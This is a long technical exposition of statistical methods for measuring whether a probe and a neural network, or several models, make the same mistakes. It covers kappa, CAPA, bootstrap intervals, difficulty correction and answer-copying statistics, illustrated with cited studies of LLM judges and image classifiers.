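*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models can grade answers to science questions. Each decision was whether one answer met one criterion. For example, one answer named nuclear fusion as the process that releases energy in stars, and a criterion required it to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The language model Qwen3-1.7B judged whether the answer met the criterion by writing "yes" or "no", and a linear probe on its activations predicted the same thing, so a mistake means the same for both.

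Xie and colleagues report how often each was right on the same 4,518 decisions:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 51.3% | 33.0% | 84.3% |
| Probe wrong | 7.8% | 7.9% | 15.7% |
| Total | 59.1% | 40.9% | 100% |

The paper uses these figures to show that the probe is the better judge, but they also let us measure agreement in errors. Observed agreement is 59.2%, compared with the 56.2% expected by chance. If the probe's and the network's mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 6.4% of the decisions, but both are wrong on 7.9%.

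| Measure | Value | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of errors | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Odds ratio | 1.6 | No limit |

The probe was wrong on 19% of the decisions that the network's output got wrong and 13% of those that the output got right. The covariance between their errors is about 16% of its maximum, so the probe and the output share slightly more mistakes than chance would produce but far fewer than they could.

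A low kappa doesn't rule out that the network uses the concept. In the earlier example where noise reversed two fifths of the probe's answers, kappa is 0.08 even though the network relies entirely on the feet. But that probe was right on only 58% of the photographs, while Xie and colleagues' probe was right on 84% of the decisions, so noise is a less convincing explanation here. It seems more likely that the output often goes wrong for reasons that don't affect what the probe reads. The most obvious is a bias toward "yes", since the network wrongly accepts criteria in 33.7% of all decisions and wrongly rejects them in only 4.2%.

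### Labels, unparsed outputs and a shared lean

Even the small excess in this table may not reflect anything shared inside the model. Xie and colleagues trained the probe on labels from GPT-4o, a larger language model made by OpenAI, and scored both the probe and Qwen against GPT-4o's labels. This avoids the circularity of training the probe on Qwen's outputs, but when GPT-4o is wrong and both the probe and Qwen are right, the table records a joint mistake.

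Errors in GPT-4o's labels could explain the excess. If the labels are wrong on a random 9% of decisions and the two readers' real mistakes are unrelated, then with the accuracies in the table, the readers would appear to be wrong together on 7.9% of decisions, which matches the observed figure. This error rate is plausible. When people checked 600 decisions from a different dataset, they agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of them, weighted by the importance of the criterion. Real labelling errors are probably not random, and a probe trained on them may learn some of them, so this is a possible explanation rather than an estimate.

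Some of the output's mistakes also seem to be failures to give a readable answer. The output was wrong on 40.9% of the decisions, but wrong acceptances and wrong rejections add up to only 37.9%. The other 3% are probably outputs that the researchers' software couldn't read as "yes" or "no", which the researchers treat as invalid predictions. These outputs give no evidence of how the model judged the criterion.

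The effect of removing these cases depends on how often the probe was right on them. If it was right on all of them, the odds ratio rises to 1.7 and kappa to 0.09. If it was wrong on all of them, the odds ratio falls to 0.98 and kappa to zero. If it was wrong at its usual rate, the odds ratio stays at 1.6. With so little agreement in a study, unreadable outputs need a separate category.

A probe and a network can also share mistakes because both favour the same answer. Grass can hide a bird's webbed feet but rarely makes unwebbed feet look webbed, so the bird probe and the bird network will both mostly make mistakes by answering "not webbed". Suppose half of the birds have webbed feet, and the probe and the network each misclassify 30% of the webbed birds and 2% of the others. Even if their mistakes are unrelated within each group, kappa for their mistakes across all the birds is 0.15.

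The researcher can remove this effect by making one table for webbed birds and another for the rest. Gorbett and colleagues' use of only false claims serves the same purpose, since every mistake on a false claim is a wrong acceptance. Separate tables for met and unmet criteria would help with Xie and colleagues' data, because the output's mistakes are mostly wrong acceptances, while most of the probe's are wrong rejections (9.0% of all decisions, compared with 6.7% for wrong acceptances).

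### Confidence intervals

A single kappa value doesn't show how much kappa would change with another set of items. Klein and colleagues estimate this with a bootstrap. They draw N items at random with replacement from the original N, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Each item keeps both readers' results. They recalculate kappa on the new sample, repeat this many times and take the range that contains the central 95% of the values.

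Bootstrapping works poorly when mistakes are rare. If the network is wrong on 2 of 100 photographs, about 13% of the bootstrap samples contain neither of them. Kappa is then zero, or undefined if the probe is also perfect on that sample. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that such cases make the estimates too low when there are few items and accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

The items also need to be independent, or the researcher has to resample them in groups. Xie and colleagues' 4,518 decisions come from only 300 questions, about 15 per question, and one confusing question can affect many decisions. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for kappa would run from about 0.04 to 0.09. Xie and colleagues resampled whole questions to get the intervals around their judges' scores, and an interval for kappa should be computed the same way.

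The interval would include zero if the clustering of decisions by question multiplied the variance of kappa by about eight. With 15 decisions per question, clustering could multiply it by at most about 15. Kappa is therefore probably above zero in this table, but this is much less certain than it would be if the decisions were independent. A researcher with 20 photographs of each bird has the same problem and should resample birds rather than individual photographs.

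### Testing against independent readers

Klein and colleagues also describe a test of whether unrelated readers could produce an observed kappa. The readers' true accuracies are unknown, so the test draws an accuracy for each reader from a beta distribution whose parameters are that reader's numbers of right and wrong answers. It then simulates N right or wrong results for each reader independently, calculates kappa and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of simulated kappas at least as far from zero as the observed one.

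Geirhos and colleagues similarly simulated 100,000 experiments of 160 items each to plot the range of kappas expected by chance. They did this partly because Cohen's original formula for the confidence interval is wrong, though they note that influential publications still use it.

A small p-value rules out unrelated mistakes, but not a common cause such as difficult photographs.

### How many items are enough

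For unrelated readers with the same accuracy, kappa varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, where N is the number of items. 95% of values lie within about 0.20 of zero with 100 items and within about 0.06 with 1,000. If the true kappa is 0.07, a researcher needs roughly 1,600 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Measuring kappa precisely also takes many items. When Klein and colleagues simulated readers with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items per reader and accuracies around 75%, and advise against accuracies above 90%.

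This conflicts slightly with their advice to choose items that the reference reader gets right half of the time. The bird network chooses among many species, so 50% accuracy is far better than guessing, and the researcher can balance the sample. If the network only had to answer "webbed" or "not webbed", 50% accuracy on harder photographs would mean it was guessing, so she would have to add more of its natural mistakes instead.

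### Two rankings with intervals added

Klein and colleagues applied their methods to two benchmarks that compare image networks with people. One of them, Model-VS-Human, contains distorted photographs and drawings that people and 52 networks sorted into 16 categories. It has 17 kinds of distortion, most at several strengths. Each strength has 160 to 640 images and usually four to six people. A network's final score is an average of its kappas with individual people over all of these conditions.

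The main conclusion, that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people, held when the images were resampled and the whole calculation was repeated. The differences between networks were much less certain, since every network's interval overlapped its neighbours'. Their general order was still fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 94% of the pairs kept their order.

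The gap between people and networks may partly reflect their different accuracies. Geirhos and colleagues found that people averaged 75% accuracy on black silhouettes of objects, while networks averaged 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies can't have a kappa above 0.56, while two people who are both right 75% of the time can reach 1. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have closer accuracies than a person and a network do, so we should expect higher kappas between people for that reason alone.

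The other benchmark, Brain-Score, ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, and includes their error consistency with people. It doesn't store the networks' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues couldn't resample them. Instead, they used the copy model to simulate answers with the published kappas, assuming that each network's accuracy was in the middle of the range its kappa allowed. A vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to text, came first, as it had in Model-VS-Human, but any of the top ten could have been second.

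Comparisons between layers or probes are similarly uncertain. If the bird probe's kappa with the network is 0.30 at layer eight and 0.38 at layer ten, 400 photographs are probably too few to show that layer ten is better. Because both kappas come from the same photographs, the researcher should calculate both on each bootstrap sample and look at the interval for their difference.

### Counting which wrong answer each reader chose

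Kappa treats any two mistakes as agreement. If the correct digit is 4, a probe that reads 5 and a network that outputs 9 count as agreeing because both are wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, a stricter measure can count only matching answers, but this requires estimating how often two wrong answers would match by chance.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) proposes such a measure for multiple-choice questions, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It uses the same formula as kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. This sum is the chance that both models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement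 is the average of these sums over all questions.

To calculate expected agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has k options, expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

CAPA's main assumption is that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, which is why it divides by k − 1. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so CAPA becomes kappa if we also replace the probabilities with definite answers. Ordinary kappa on the chosen options would estimate chance agreement from how often each model picks each option. Goel and colleagues reject this for multiple-choice questions because the order of the options is arbitrary, so "option B" means something different in each question.

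Wrong answers are often spread very unevenly across the options, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, always give definite answers and fail independently. They are both wrong on 9% of the questions. If their wrong answers were evenly spread, they would choose the same wrong option on a third of those questions, and CAPA would be zero. If the more plausible options make them agree on two thirds instead, CAPA is 0.06, about as large as the kappa in Xie and colleagues' table.

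The problem grows with the number of options. A network that chooses among 200 species has 199 ways to misname a mallard, but most of its wrong answers will be other ducks. Assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly would make any match look like strong evidence. When the categories are fixed, Goel and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a match from how often each model wrongly names each category. This would account for a network that names pintails too often, but not for pintails being an especially likely wrong answer when the bird is a mallard. For free-form answers, they set the chance of two wrong answers matching to zero, which is reasonable for long answers but less so for a single digit.

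CAPA calculated from probabilities doesn't reach 1 for identical models unless they are certain of their answers. For example, if a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every two-option question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The expected agreement is also 0.58, so CAPA is zero. A researcher who wants to know whether the probe and the network fail on the same items should also calculate CAPA from definite answers.

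Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure the chance of a match instead of assuming an even spread. They compared 38 language models on ten benchmarks and sampled five answers per question from each model. For any two models, they ignore the cases where both are right and calculate how often the models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. The corresponding chance level is

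q₁q₂ / (q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂) × h.

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, assuming they fail independently. The factor h is the rate at which the remaining models' wrong answers match on the same questions. Tieman and Markou then apply the kappa formula to the observed and expected rates. They found that the wrong answers of two different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly. CAPA ranked pairs of models almost identically to their measure but gave higher values.

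This approach assumes that the remaining models show how unrelated models would choose among the wrong options. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from similar training data, h counts the resulting agreement as chance. The bird researcher would also need other networks or probes that answer the same question and whose wrong answers are a sensible baseline for hers.

She can use either measure only if the probe and the network choose from the same options. The digit probes in the arithmetic experiment meet this condition, as do the combined probes for layout, shape and edge. A probe for webbed feet meets it only if she converts each species name into "webbed" or "not webbed". With two options, CAPA for definite answers is the same as kappa.

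With two options, two wrong answers must match, so h is 1. Tieman and Markou's measure still differs from kappa because it excludes joint successes from the observed rate. For Xie and colleagues' table, the measure is 0.04 and kappa is 0.07. But the error rates in the chance level still depend on all the items, and neither measure corrects for differences in difficulty between items. If we added another 4,518 decisions so easy that both readers got every one right, Tieman and Markou's measure would therefore rise to 0.11 and kappa to 0.19.

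## Removing agreement that comes from difficult inputs

Adding easy items raises kappa because its chance correction treats all items as equally difficult. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the correction by imagining that each observer tosses an unfair coin for every patient, with a fixed bias that matches how often that observer answers "abnormal". But a probe and a network may both do worse on inputs from dusk, and then they will share more mistakes than two such coins would.

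### Agreement within and between difficulty levels

Suppose the bird researcher scores 1,000 photographs, half of them taken in good light and half at dusk.

| | Good light | Dusk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 125 | 135 |
| Only the probe wrong | 40 | 75 | 115 |
| Only the network wrong | 40 | 125 | 165 |
| Both right | 410 | 175 | 585 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Over all the photographs, the probe is wrong on 25% and the network on 30%. The covariance of their errors is 0.135 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.06, and kappa is 0.30. This covariance is the sum of two parts:

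C = (average covariance within the levels) + (covariance of the error rates between the levels).

In good light, both error rates are 10%, and the covariance is 0.02 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. At dusk, the error rates are 40% and 50%, and the covariance is 0.25 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.05. The average covariance within the two light levels is therefore 0.03. The other 0.03 comes from both error rates rising at dusk, so the light accounts for half of the kappa. This split is exact for any grouping of the items, as long as each group is weighted by its size.

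Conditional agreement is the agreement in errors that remains among items of equal difficulty. Only this agreement could show that the probe and the network share something more specific than a tendency to make errors in bad light.

The covariance between levels can also be negative. If some photographs show only a bird's legs and others only its head, the feet are easy to read in the photographs where the species is hard to name. The overall covariance would then understate the conditional agreement. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) found errors in both directions when it pooled data from several African languages. The correlation between one statistic of a model's activations and the outcome of interest fell from 0.296 to 0.061 once language was held fixed. For another statistic, it went from −0.009 to −0.127.

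### How much kappa difficulty alone can produce

Dusk photographs also differ from one another, so the researcher could in principle treat each one as its own level. But a trained network always gives the same answer to the same photograph, so it isn't clear what its chance of error on a single photograph would mean.

Software engineers met this problem when they asked whether separately written programs would fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that fails on an input will keep failing on it until someone removes the fault. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) describe how Eckhardt and Lee imagined drawing programs at random from all those that a development process might produce. An input's difficulty is the chance that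 a program drawn this way fails on it. For the bird network, difficulty is the chance that a network trained in the same way from another random start would misname the bird.

Now take two readers that both have success probability p on an item and are otherwise independent. Both are wrong on that item with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over the items, this equals (1 − m)² + Var(p), where m is the mean of p and Var(p) is its variance. The first term is what chance agreement predicts, so the covariance of the errors is Var(p). Both readers have accuracy m, which makes the denominator of kappa 2m(1 − m), and therefore

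kappa = 2Var(p) / 2m(1 − m) = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)).

If half of the items have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.5, then m is 0.7, Var(p) is 0.04 and kappa is 0.19. Kappa is 0 when all items are equally difficult and 1 when every item has a success probability of either 0 or 1. The denominator is the total variance of a reader's right and wrong results, so kappa here is the share of that variance that comes from differences between items. Medical researchers call this ratio the intraclass kappa, and *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN Checklist* uses it to measure how well ratings distinguish between articles.

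Different photographs will usually be difficult for a probe for feet and a network that names species. In that case, the covariance of their success probabilities replaces Var(p). Littlewood and Miller made this generalisation for programs written by different methods. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) explain in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* that the covariance can be negative because an input may be difficult for one method and easy for another.

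Systems that never exchange information can still fail on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested programs that AI agents had written separately and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, about 115 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. That estimate ignores that some inputs are harder than others, so the excess doesn't show that the agents made the same programming mistake.

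### Thirteen networks on the same images

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the agreement between image networks might come from the images. They trained a standard ResNet-18 and variants of it, most of which changed one thing, such as the starting weights, the order of the training images, the optimiser or the architecture. They compared the networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Accuracies ranged from 66% to 71%, and the variants' kappas with the original network were all around 0.7. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than allowing small random variations in the graphics card's arithmetic.

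The researchers then compared 13 of these networks. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images, all 13 were wrong on 14.3%, and they differed on the remaining 37.5%. If the images had been equally difficult and the networks had made errors independently, all 13 would have been right on only about 0.8% of the images and all 13 wrong on almost none.

With these shares, if the success probability is 1 for the first group, 0 for the second and 0.5 for the remaining images, then m is 0.67 and Var(p) is 0.128. The formula gives a kappa of 0.58 from difficulty alone. The remaining images probably vary in difficulty, however. If their success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, kappa would be 0.72, about what Meding and colleagues observed.

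This calculation shows that difficulty could account for all of the agreement, but not that it does. The shares come from the same 13 networks, and networks that had all learned the same flawed strategy would also fail together on many images. An artificial dataset of random-noise images gives better evidence. Its 100 classes differed only in how strong the noise was. Neighbouring classes overlap more as the noise gets stronger, which is a statistical fact that doesn't depend on any network. This overlap predicted the accuracy on each class very well. The networks' kappas were about as high on this dataset as on ImageNet.

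People can also recognise the difficult images, so at least some of the difficulty is visible in the picture. Meding and colleagues showed nine people 149 pairs of ImageNet images and asked which image in each pair would be easier for a network. In each pair, every network had got one image right and the other wrong. Participants chose correctly 81% of the time on average, with individual scores from 72% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

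In a second experiment, eight people described 300 images. The networks' mean accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main object and 37% on images without one. It was 61% when the objects looked normal and 34% when they appeared in a very odd position or view. None of these features fully explained which images the networks got wrong.

### What happens when the extreme images are removed

To test whether the images caused the agreement, Meding and colleagues removed the ones that every network got right and the ones that every network got wrong. Kappa fell sharply, and for many pairs of networks it approached zero. They concluded that the networks differ substantially and that the removed images had hidden the differences.

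Using the networks' own agreement to choose which images to remove can distort kappa. If three independent readers each toss a fair coin for every item, the eight possible patterns of right and wrong are equally likely, and each pair of readers has a kappa of zero. Removing the two patterns in which all three agree leaves six. Each pair agrees in two of those six, so its observed agreement is 1/3 while its expected agreement is still 1/2. Kappa is now (1/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) = −1/3, although the readers still toss their coins independently.

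Meding and colleagues reply to this objection that the removal does not trivially cause the fall, because two networks can still agree or disagree on the remaining images. They are right that the coin-flipping effect is tiny in their case. For m independent coin-flippers, kappa after removal is −1/(2^(m−1) − 1), which is −0.07 for five readers and −0.0002 for 13. With only two readers, such as one probe and one network, it is −1, because only the items on which they disagree remain.

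But using many networks doesn't solve the problem when their results are related. Imagine 13 networks and a set of equally difficult images. On 60% of the images, a single coin toss decides whether all 13 networks are right or wrong, and on the rest there is a separate toss for each network. Every pair of networks has a kappa of 0.60. Removing the images on which all 13 agree removes all the shared results, and kappa falls to almost zero. The networks would also all be right on about 30% of the images and all wrong on about 30%, and a dataset containing trivial and impossible images would produce the same pattern.

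The size of the fall in kappa also follows from the original counts. Two of the 13 networks that each have 69% accuracy, and a kappa of 0.7 with each other, disagree on 12.8% of all images. All these disagreements are in the 37.5% of images that remain after the removal, so the pair disagrees on about a third of those images, and its kappa on them has to be about 0.31. A pair with the same accuracies and an original kappa of 0.57 would fall to zero. We therefore can't tell from the removal whether difficult images or shared habits produced the agreement, because either would have led to the same counts.

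### Measuring difficulty with other networks

The remedy is to estimate difficulty from networks outside the comparison. To compare her probe with network A, the bird researcher can train ten other networks and count how many misname the bird in each photograph. She can then use this count to remove or group photographs. In the example with three coin-flippers, removing items because other coin-flippers agreed on them would leave kappa at zero.

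A single outside network is not enough, because its errors are likely to reflect both the difficulty of an item and the network's own weaknesses (*What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, 2026). Even ten networks give a noisy count. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, grouping items by the results of k outside networks leaves 2/(k + 2) of the variance in difficulty inside the groups. With ten networks, a sixth of the variance remains, and difficulty still adds about 0.06 to kappa, down from 0.33. With 38 networks, a twentieth remains.

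The researcher can also estimate how difficult the feet are to read by training the same kind of probe on each of the outside networks. In principle, either measure would be enough, because difficulty produces agreement only through the covariance of the probe's and the network's success probabilities, and this covariance is zero whenever either probability is constant. But both measures are noisy, so using them together should remove more of the unwanted agreement.

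People can supply a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on networks. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) measures the difficulty of 339 mathematics exam questions by the error rates of a nationwide cohort of students. These rates helped predict language models' accuracy more than question length or the points examiners assigned did. The paper rejects disagreement among models as a measure of difficulty because that would define difficulty by the models' own weaknesses.

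Asking a model to rate the difficulty is easier but much less effective. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models' difficulty ratings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.31 with how often the models were wrong. Taking the ratings into account removed between 0% and 35% of the extra variation in errors, partly because the models rated almost everything as easy. One model put all 250 items in the lowest two levels. Agreement that remains after such a weak correction may still be due to difficulty.

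### Testing agreement at equal difficulty

Once each photograph has a difficulty level, the researcher can make a separate table for each level and combine the results. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is the standard way to do this. In each level, let a be the number of photographs that both got wrong, d the number both got right, b and c the numbers that only one of them got wrong, and n the total. Then

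odds ratio = (sum of ad/n over the levels) / (sum of bc/n over the levels).

For the table above, this is (8.2 + 43.75) / (3.2 + 18.75) = 2.4. The odds ratio for all 1,000 photographs together is 4.2, so much of the association came from the light, but some remains. A single ratio is a fair summary here because the ratios in good light (2.6) and at dusk (2.3) are similar. If they differed widely, she should report them separately.

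A level adds nothing to either sum if the probe or the network is always right or always wrong on it. The method therefore ignores trivial and impossible photographs, as Meding and colleagues wanted. If outside networks define the levels, the method also avoids selecting photographs by the agreement it is meant to measure.

A permutation test shows whether luck could explain the remaining agreement. The researcher shuffles the network's right and wrong results among photographs in the same difficulty level, counts the joint mistakes and repeats this thousands of times. Each shuffle keeps both error rates in every level but breaks any link between the mistakes on individual photographs. In the example, the shuffled data would contain an average of about 105 joint mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 6. The observed number is 135, so luck is a very poor explanation. Shuffling across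 all the photographs would give an average of only 75 and exaggerate the evidence.

With many levels, some tables become very small. Logistic regression avoids this by treating difficulty as a number:

log-odds that the network is wrong = α + β × (1 if the probe is wrong, otherwise 0) + γ × difficulty.

Here e^β is the odds ratio between the two sets of mistakes at a fixed difficulty. The researcher can add terms for the photograph's brightness and the bird's size and species. The equation assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with difficulty. If they don't, β includes some of the remaining effect of difficulty, so she should check that fitting a curved relationship gives a similar estimate.

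Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty and ability together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, use one in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly success on the item depends on ability, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Once these parameters are fitted, the predicted probabilities are subtracted from the actual results, and correlations are calculated between the residuals.

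Jo and colleagues applied this to 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and to 451 models on 11,994 harder ones. Two earlier measures, including Goel and colleagues' CAPA, showed strong agreement between the models, as did an item response model in which all questions were equally difficult. When Jo and colleagues let difficulty vary between questions, the correlations became much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

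### When the correction removes the evidence

These smaller correlations don't settle whether the models err independently, because correcting for difficulty can also remove agreement that has another cause. Jo and colleagues show this with 40 random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees) trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Random forests should make similar mistakes because they learn in a similar way. But when the researchers estimated difficulty from the forests alone, almost no correlation remained, because the items that forests tended to get wrong counted as difficult. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added logistic regressions, neural networks and artificial models with random results to the estimate.

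The same thing can happen to the bird researcher if webbed feet make the photographs hard for every network. Suppose network A names the wrong species exactly when it represents the feet incorrectly, which happens on 100 of 1,000 photographs. A perfect probe makes the same 100 mistakes, so kappa is 1. Suppose the ten outside networks also rely on the feet and represent them incorrectly in the same 100 photographs. The probe and network A are then always wrong in the most difficult level, which consists of these photographs, and always right in the other level. Neither level has any variation, so the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is zero divided by zero, and all the evidence that network A uses the feet is lost.

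The result is different if the networks fail on different photographs. Suppose grass covers part of the feet in 200 photographs, and each network represents the feet incorrectly in its own random half of them. The probe and network A still succeed or fail together, however many outside networks fail on a photograph. Kappa is 1 in every level where network A gets some identifications right and some wrong.

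Using similar networks to correct for difficulty therefore leaves only the mistakes peculiar to network A. If the probe shares these, that is much better evidence than a raw kappa, because the photographs alone can't explain why network A failed and the others didn't. The shared mistakes could still come from information lost inside network A. If no agreement remains, network A may not use the concept, or it may use it in the same way as all the other networks.

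A better statistical model can't resolve this ambiguity. Jo and colleagues prove that a model with independent readers can reproduce any pattern of right and wrong results if it allows enough hidden differences between items. The proof gives each item a success probability of 1 for every reader who got it right and 0 for every reader who got it wrong. In their data, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero as they gave items and models more dimensions on which to differ. They recommend deciding on theoretical grounds what the correction may explain away, then checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable choices.

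The bird researcher's correction should cover everything that makes a photograph difficult except the feet. She can use brightness, distance and blur, as long as she measures them over the whole bird. She can also train the outside networks on photographs in which she has painted over the feet. These networks can't use webbing, so their mistakes show how hard it is to name the bird from everything else. If grass hides the legs as well as the feet, the networks will also make more mistakes on those photographs, and the correction will account for the hidden legs.

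She should report the agreement uncorrected, after this correction, and after the correction based on ordinary networks. If the agreement remains in all three cases, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. If only the correction based on ordinary networks removes it, the feet may cause difficulty for all the networks, and intervening on the network would be more informative than further statistics.

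### Wrong labels and ambiguous items

Wrong labels may explain the few extra shared mistakes in Xie and colleagues' table, and they can affect the bird photographs too. If someone has filed a photograph of a coot under "mallard", and the researcher labels the feet by species, both the species label and the feet label are wrong. The network that answers "coot" and the probe that outputs "not webbed" will both count as mistaken.

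Even a few such photographs can raise kappa. Suppose the probe and the network each make real mistakes on 10% of photographs, independently of each other. If 3% of the photographs carry the name of a species with the other kind of feet, kappa is about 0.19 rather than 0. Grouping by difficulty doesn't reliably help, because the outside networks also appear to fail on these photographs. The researcher can avoid most of the problem by having someone label the feet from the photograph without seeing the species name, so that a mistake in one label usually doesn't affect the other.

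Around 6% of ImageNet's validation images have label errors, according to earlier work that Meding and colleagues cite. They found that these errors account for only a small part of the images that every network got wrong. They also checked whether ambiguous labels explained the images on which the networks differed. At least one of five human raters had disagreed with the others on 9% of these images, compared with 8.8% of the whole set. This check is incomplete because the raters had seen only images that a program had already flagged as suspicious. It also leaves out the images that every network got wrong, where ambiguity seems more likely to matter because they often contain several objects.

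Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how much a faulty answer key contributes to shared errors. They gave 15 language models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too large has an error of 2. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. Differences between questions accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors.

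Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that are less sensitive to extreme quantities. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but the correlations were still between 0.60 and 0.69 after this trend was removed. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that similar training texts, the wording of the questions or errors in the answer key could produce such correlations.

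On 29 of the 529 questions, the models' estimates were close together but differed from the answer key by a factor of about 30 or more, which suggested that the key might be wrong. Four of these questions had answers that could be verified independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical size of the models' average error on a question by only 5.3%, from 1.41 to 1.34 powers of ten, so the answer key was not the main source of error.

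The rule has the same weakness as removing the extreme images. It selects questions on which the models agree with each other but not with the answer key, which would also happen if all the models shared a misconception. Here the bias makes the conclusion safer, because removing even the most suspicious shared errors changed little. But the rule misses smaller errors in the key, and the 5.3% refers to the size of the errors, not the correlation between models.

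Removing shared mistakes in this way would directly lower kappa. The bird researcher should instead draw random photographs from each of the four cells of her table and ask experts to relabel them without knowing which cell they came from. If the experts find wrong labels on 20% of the photographs sampled from the "both wrong" cell, she can estimate how many of those joint mistakes are real and recalculate kappa from the corrected counts. Photographs on which the experts disagree belong in a separate table, because neither answer is clearly a mistake.

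## Comparing the content of the mistakes, including people's

When the probe misses the webbing on a mallard, kappa counts the same joint mistake whether the network answers "pintail", another duck with webbed feet, or "pheasant", a bird without them. We would expect a network that had also missed the webbing to answer "pheasant" rather than "pintail", so the researcher can learn more by looking at which wrong answers the network gives.

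### Why the same wrong answer is stronger evidence

Bad light can make the probe and the network fail together, but it doesn't by itself push them towards the same wrong answers. People and a model can also find the same items hard but make different mistakes on them. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares the vision-language model LLaVA with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, on a picture-naming test. On seven of the ten hardest pictures, the patients' most common mistake was to say something that isn't a word. LLaVA mostly gave no answer or named something related. If we counted only failures, these different mistakes would look like agreement.

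How strongly a match suggests that the network uses the concept depends on how likely the match would be if the network didn't use it. Suppose the probe has missed the webbing and the network has misnamed the bird. Suppose also that in such cases the network names a species without webbing 90% of the time if it relies on the feet, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each match then triples the odds that the network relies on the feet. But if a network that ignores the feet would name such a species 80% of the time, a match hardly changes the odds.

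The mallard in the earlier example stood in tall grass, where one might expect a pheasant. A network that classifies birds by their background could answer "pheasant" without representing the feet, so the researcher needs to know how strongly each photograph suggests each wrong answer.

### A baseline from copied exams

Examiners face the same problem when two students hand in the same wrong answers. Romero, Riascos and Jara note in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014) that two people with similar schooling are likely to answer alike without copying. Wollack introduced omega, a widely used statistic for detecting copying, in 1997. To use it, the examiner takes the suspected source's answers as fixed and estimates how many of them the suspected copier would have matched without copying.

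The estimate comes from a model of how students choose among the options. For a student of ability θ, the probability of choosing option v is

P(v) = e^(ξᵥ + λᵥθ) / (sum of e^(ξₕ + λₕθ) over all options h).

Here ξᵥ reflects how popular the option is, and λᵥ reflects how its popularity changes with ability. The examiner estimates both from all the students' answers. Suppose that students as able as the suspected copier choose A, the right answer, 50% of the time, B 35%, C 10% and D 5%. The chance of an innocent match is then 0.35 if the source chose B, but only 0.05 if the source chose D.

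Let πᵢ be this chance for question i, and let M be the number of questions on which the two students gave the same answer. Then

omega = (M − sum of πᵢ) / √(sum of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)).

This statistic is the number of matches minus the expected number, divided by the standard error of that difference. A match on D adds 0.95 to the numerator and a match on B adds 0.65, so matches on less popular answers count more.

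Romero and colleagues prove that if the πᵢ are correct, looking for a large M is the most powerful test that uses only the number of matches. But that number includes matching right answers, which reveal little. *Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R* (Zopluoglu, 2019) describes an index that counts matching right and wrong answers separately. In an eight-question example, two independent students would match on an average of 3.75 right answers and 1.17 wrong ones. If they match on five answers, the probability of a result at least as extreme is 0.53 when all five are right, 0.45 when three are right and two are wrong, and 0.03 when one is right and four are wrong.

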